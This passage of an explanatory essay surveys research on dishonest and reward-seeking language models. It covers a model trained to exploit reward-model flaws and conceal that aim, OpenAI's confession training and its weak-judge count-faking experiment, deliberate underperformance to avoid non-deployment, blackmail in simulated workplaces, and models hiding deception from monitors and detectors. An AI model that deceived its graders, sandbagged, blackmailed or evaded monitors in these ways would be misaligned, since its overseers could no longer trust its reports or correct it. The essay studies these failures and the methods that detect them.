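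They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The other five served as a test, because only a model that had learned the general aim of scoring well with reward models would exploit them too. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have earned the same reward throughout training. The model began to exploit the five, and it also adopted new preferences described in a news article it had just been shown. Further training taught it to conceal its aim when questioned.

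Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found its aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it. The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features that people can try to interpret, and others gave the model unusual prompts. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning would also have worked.

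So access to the data mattered at least as much as access to the activations. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the data stated the aim in plain words. In a run like o3's, nobody writes down that the model should please the grader, and the tendency would have to emerge from millions of separate rewards. But the game was also unrealistically hard in one way, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to hide its aim.

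In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B. Before the concealment training, the model readily explained when questioned that flaws in reward models had shaped its answers. After the training, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. But one internal feature still activated on the words where the model exploited a flaw, and on the documents that had described the flaws. The researchers did not run another auditing game, so they don't know whether a team that didn't already know the secret would have noticed this feature.

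Anthropic has looked for similar signs in its ordinary models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second finding is stronger because it shows that the model was using the representation.

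### Does training favour the honest policy anyway?

One reply is that the rest of the training process favours the honest policy, even though the score can't separate the two. A model already has tendencies when reinforcement learning begins. If it works straightforwardly in 99 attempts out of 100 and thinks about its grader in one, and both approaches succeed equally often, the algorithm has 99 times as many chances to reinforce straightforward work. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that models which have just learned to follow instructions have reasonably good values, but says the risk is highest in the reinforcement learning that comes next.

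Honesty might also be the simpler policy. Du and colleagues found that a truth direction already exists in base models and survives post-training, so a model could answer honestly by using that direction, whereas a human simulator has to work out what somebody else would believe. But base models have had a lot of practice at this, because pretraining consists of predicting what people write. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also worried that a very capable system might represent the world so differently from us that translating its representations would be harder than simulating a person.

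The best evidence for the reply comes from training models on good conduct. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and openness about the model's own thinking, improved behaviour on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. After 100 training steps and about 51,000 sampled answers, the model did better in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests. It was also harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

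Good conduct can therefore spread beyond the training tasks, at least in some models, just as misconduct can. This means it isn't just a habit tied to those tasks, but it could still come from reward-seeking. A model that had learned "graders like truthful answers" would also give truthful answers in new subject areas, especially when the questions looked like a test. The early o3 checkpoint and the original Kimi K2.5 support the reply in a different way, since both focused much less on the grader than their later versions did. This suggests that training adds reward-seeking, and that a developer might catch it while it is still weak.

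Researchers could test the reply more directly with Højmark and colleagues' method. They could take a model trained for truthfulness, teach one copy that graders now prefer confident falsehoods, and see whether that copy still tells the truth. The same test would work for a model rewarded separately for admitting misconduct.

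## Attempts to train honesty directly

InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness above truth, ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, and each model learned roughly what people had rewarded. The strongest general defence of output-level training is that if failures come from poor signals, developers can improve the signals. Several groups have now tried to reward honesty directly.

### The case for better signals

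In 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, people who had developed RLHF at OpenAI argued that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they judge best. They expected this basic version to struggle wherever consequences are hard to judge. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, also train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, so researchers needed a working version of RLHF before they could try them.

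Critics object that RLHF hides problems, because it trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Defenders answer that researchers can still produce realistic failures to study by training a model against a deliberately weak judge and having a stronger one check the results. They also say that whether a model learns to deceive its raters is an empirical question. A model's first attempts at deception will probably be clumsy, and raters will penalise the ones they catch. The model may then become honest in general or only learn to deceive more carefully.

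Recent models give the defence some support. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, the number of flags may have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

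There is better evidence of improvement in accuracy than in honesty. Ren and colleagues measured the two separately in 2025 and found that larger models knew more but did not lie less under pressure. This is a reason not to wait for general progress to make models honest, but it is not evidence against training them for honesty directly.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most direct attempt so far. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write an ordinary answer and then a "confession". The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions that applied to the answer, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that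 cheated can get additional reward for admitting it without losing any reward for the answer.

A hypothetical example shows why this separation matters. A model has cheated on a task and earned 1 point, and it can earn another if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts true admissions 90% of the time and false denials 50% of the time.

| What the model does | Average total if the rewards are separate | Average total if the model loses the answer's point whenever it admits cheating or the judge rejects its denial |
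|---|---|---|
| Admits cheating | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Denies cheating | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With separate rewards, honesty earns more reward on average whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial, even if the judge is easy to fool. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) call honesty "the path of least resistance" for this reason. A model that rigged a test can show how it did so, and a judge can check that claim more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. The judge also needs no answer key, so OpenAI could add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of confining them to special safety exercises.

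Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

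In one test, the model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. The same weak model judged the confessions, yet they became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every failure, because admitting the false counts was even easier than fooling the judge about the text.

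### Did the training make the model more honest?

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's failed confessions either. The tests tempted the model to misbehave, but not clearly to lie about it afterwards, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. Training might instead have made the confessions more thorough.

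The follow-up by Barak and colleagues fits that reading. They used a newer version of the training and sorted confessions by how they dealt with the misbehaviour each test targeted. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. This improves the reports for readers, and it isn't simply the result of pleasing the training judge, because a different judge with different instructions graded these tests.

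The confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, which is generous, because the motive distinguishes deliberate underperformance from an ordinary mistake.

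The weak-judge experiment is better evidence of a gain in honesty, because the model really was misleading its judge. But OpenAI did not run the same experiment without training the confessions. Its researchers expected that the confessions would not have improved without that training. A sceptic at Anthropic thought they might have, since models that learn to cheat often still admit it when asked.

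An independent reproduction with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, found that confessions about word counts became more honest over 100 training steps. They stayed honest when a system prompt said that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against the model. But when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it admitted its failures only about 3% of the time. In tests of models without confession training, most false confessions disappeared when the prompt made the model number every word first, which suggests that those models had been miscounting, not lying. Unlike OpenAI's experiment, the reproduction scored confessions with a program that counted the words, and its task asked for a word count after each sentence, so the model did not have to discover that method on its own. Both differences probably helped.

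### A confession is also an output

A model trained to confess could become either the direct translator described in the previous section, which reports what it did, or the human simulator, which reports what the judge would believe. One critic gives an example in which honesty is not the easiest strategy, so training could favour the simulator. A model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1% chance of noticing, while an honest explanation has a 5% chance of confusing the judge. A confession that lists a few trivial faults and omits the tampering then succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for a full confession.

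A bonus for serious admissions could correct this. If an accepted confession to tampering earns $1 + B$ and any other accepted confession earns 1, the full confession has a higher expected reward once $0.95(1+B) > 0.999$, or $B > 0.05$. But if the judge understands such explanations only a fifth of the time, $B$ has to be about 4. A false confession to tampering that the judge accepted a quarter of the time would then earn 1.25 on average, more than an ordinary truthful report.

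OpenAI's researchers have considered other remedies, such as giving the judge more computing time than the model and heavily penalising confessions that leave out tampering. They also doubt that a model can predict its judge perfectly, and a model that is unsure what the judge will notice takes a risk by staying silent. That argument is convincing for blatant cheating by current models, but weaker for a model that understands the training process better than its judge does. Developers could also plant subtle opportunities to cheat and reward the model for reporting them, but the habit of reporting would have to extend to cheats nobody planted, and a capable model might recognise the planted ones.

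Confessions also have a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about the instructions it lists without raising a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Written reasoning can reveal such problems. In their tests, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions also work when a model answers without writing any reasoning, which could matter more as models like GPT-6 Astra reveal less in their reasoning.

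OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring, since they report bad behaviour without preventing it. Even an incomplete confession can be useful. For example, if a model reports that a test accepts a rigged program, developers can repair the test so that it no longer rewards later models for cheating in that way.

### Fine-tuning on honest answers

Confessions do not change the main answer, but Anthropic tried to make main answers more honest and published its results in November 2025. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a research digest, the company compared methods on 32 models that exhibited different kinds of dishonesty. The best method was fine-tuning on examples in which a prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly. The examples were unrelated to the subjects of the tests.

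*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that the best method raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings. Training on examples where a model truthfully reports its own earlier deception raised the rate to 52%. Three of the settings used models that researchers had trained to lie, so training for honesty on one subject evidently reduced lies about others.

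The training examples have to include situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest if it already says so. An experiment by Li and others, also from 2025, shows the same thing. They fine-tuned a model to admit factual mistakes in simple question answering, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that it then also admitted to hidden objectives under adversarial questioning. But their training deliberately made the model give false answers half the time before admitting them. Without those false answers, training the model to make honest admissions had almost no effect on later tests, because it already made them. This is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI's confession training removed much dishonesty on ordinary tasks.

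Anthropic's researchers also tried to train a model to always tell the truth inside special tags in its output. They trained it to write in an unusual style inside the tags, and in one version they trained the assistant to lie in response to the same questions that it answered honestly there. None of this worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it to use the tags. Inside the tags, the model still repeated lies it had learned elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers are more hopeful about a separate channel and point to their weak-judge experiment, but Anthropic's experiment was the harder test because its models had learned to lie about particular facts.

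*Split Personality Training* puts its honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model writes its normal answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot damage the model's ordinary performance, which confession training could in principle do because it changes the weights the model uses for everything. The separation doesn't show whether the persona reports what the model knows or what its trainers expect to hear.

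Tests on models built to lie have another weakness. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that nobody has established whether many of these models believe the opposite of what they say. Training a model to repeat a falsehood may have changed its belief, and fine-tuning it to answer correctly would then improve its accuracy rather than its honesty. But according to the summary of Anthropic's study, when researchers separately asked the models whether they had lied, the replies distinguished lies from true statements with an AUROC of 0.82–0.88, which is some evidence that the models had kept much of their knowledge.

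That ability has been difficult to improve through training. In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic reported that, on new kinds of lies, models fine-tuned as lie detectors barely beat models that were only prompted. Larger models that were only prompted often did better than the fine-tuned ones.

### Ratings after the outcome

Liang and colleagues corrected their misleading shopping chatbot with hindsight feedback, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome first. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. If $U$ is the value of the result to the customer, the two kinds of feedback reward

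$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

where $b(z)$ is the customer's own belief about the product and $P$ is the simulator's. The chatbot can raise the immediate value by changing $b$, but nothing it says can change $P$.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The television has a 10% chance of being suitable, but the chatbot's pitch makes the customer 95% sure that it is. The immediate value of the pitch, based on the customer's belief, is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Its hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. A frank answer that leads the customer to buy nothing is worth 0 in both cases, so it scores below the pitch under immediate feedback but above it under hindsight.

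Liang and colleagues trained both chatbots on ratings from a language model, then tested them on 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. The participants rated the service, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
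| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

As the first row shows, a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. The effects of hindsight training also carried over to other tasks, though unevenly. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the average score for avoiding hallucination rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the rate of sycophantic answers fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

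This strongly supports the general defence of output-level training. An AI judge trained both chatbots, and telling it how the purchase turned out was enough to reverse the result. But the shopping task is unusually favourable. The chatbot could see a table of correct answers, so a true claim was also an honest one, and the simulator could look up what the customer would find. In ordinary use, developers would need a simulator that predicts the results of medical advice or a business plan. The simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to manipulate the customer, as Liang and colleagues point out, but they can still teach the chatbot to agree with the simulator when it is wrong. The researchers also expect a simple simulated outcome to be inadequate where consequences unfold over many stages.

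### Written principles and reasons

Developers can also improve the signal by writing down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model revises answers according to written principles, then chooses between answers in place of human labelers. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that such AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback. Written principles are easier to inspect than the habits of 40 labelers, but the judge can't learn from a principle such as "be honest" which statements are true, or which ones the model being trained believes.

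Anthropic has since put more effort into teaching models the reasons for good conduct. *Teaching Claude why* uses blackmail as a test case. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has completed the test without resorting to blackmail.

A developer could get that score by training on near copies of the test. Anthropic settled on training examples that differed more from it, in which a user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Success on the blackmail test is therefore better evidence that the training generalised. However, the test measures only outputs, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Models can also claim to hold a principle that does not guide what they later learn to do, as Jose and Stastny found with documents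 about reward hacking.

Giving a model reasons to be honest also leaves it room for judgement, and it can reason its way to a lie, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did about the Moon landing. A flat rule against false statements would have prevented that lie, but it would also have ruled out some legitimate fiction.

### Signals from inside the model

All these methods reward text or actions. A developer could instead add a signal from the model's activations. Papadatos and Freedman did this by using a linear probe to penalise sycophancy that ordinary RLHF had not discouraged enough, and sycophancy fell (CHAI announced the study in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, 2024). Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide its deception rather than stop deceiving. However, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) that a strong enough detector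 penalty combined with a strong enough KL penalty can produce honest behaviour.
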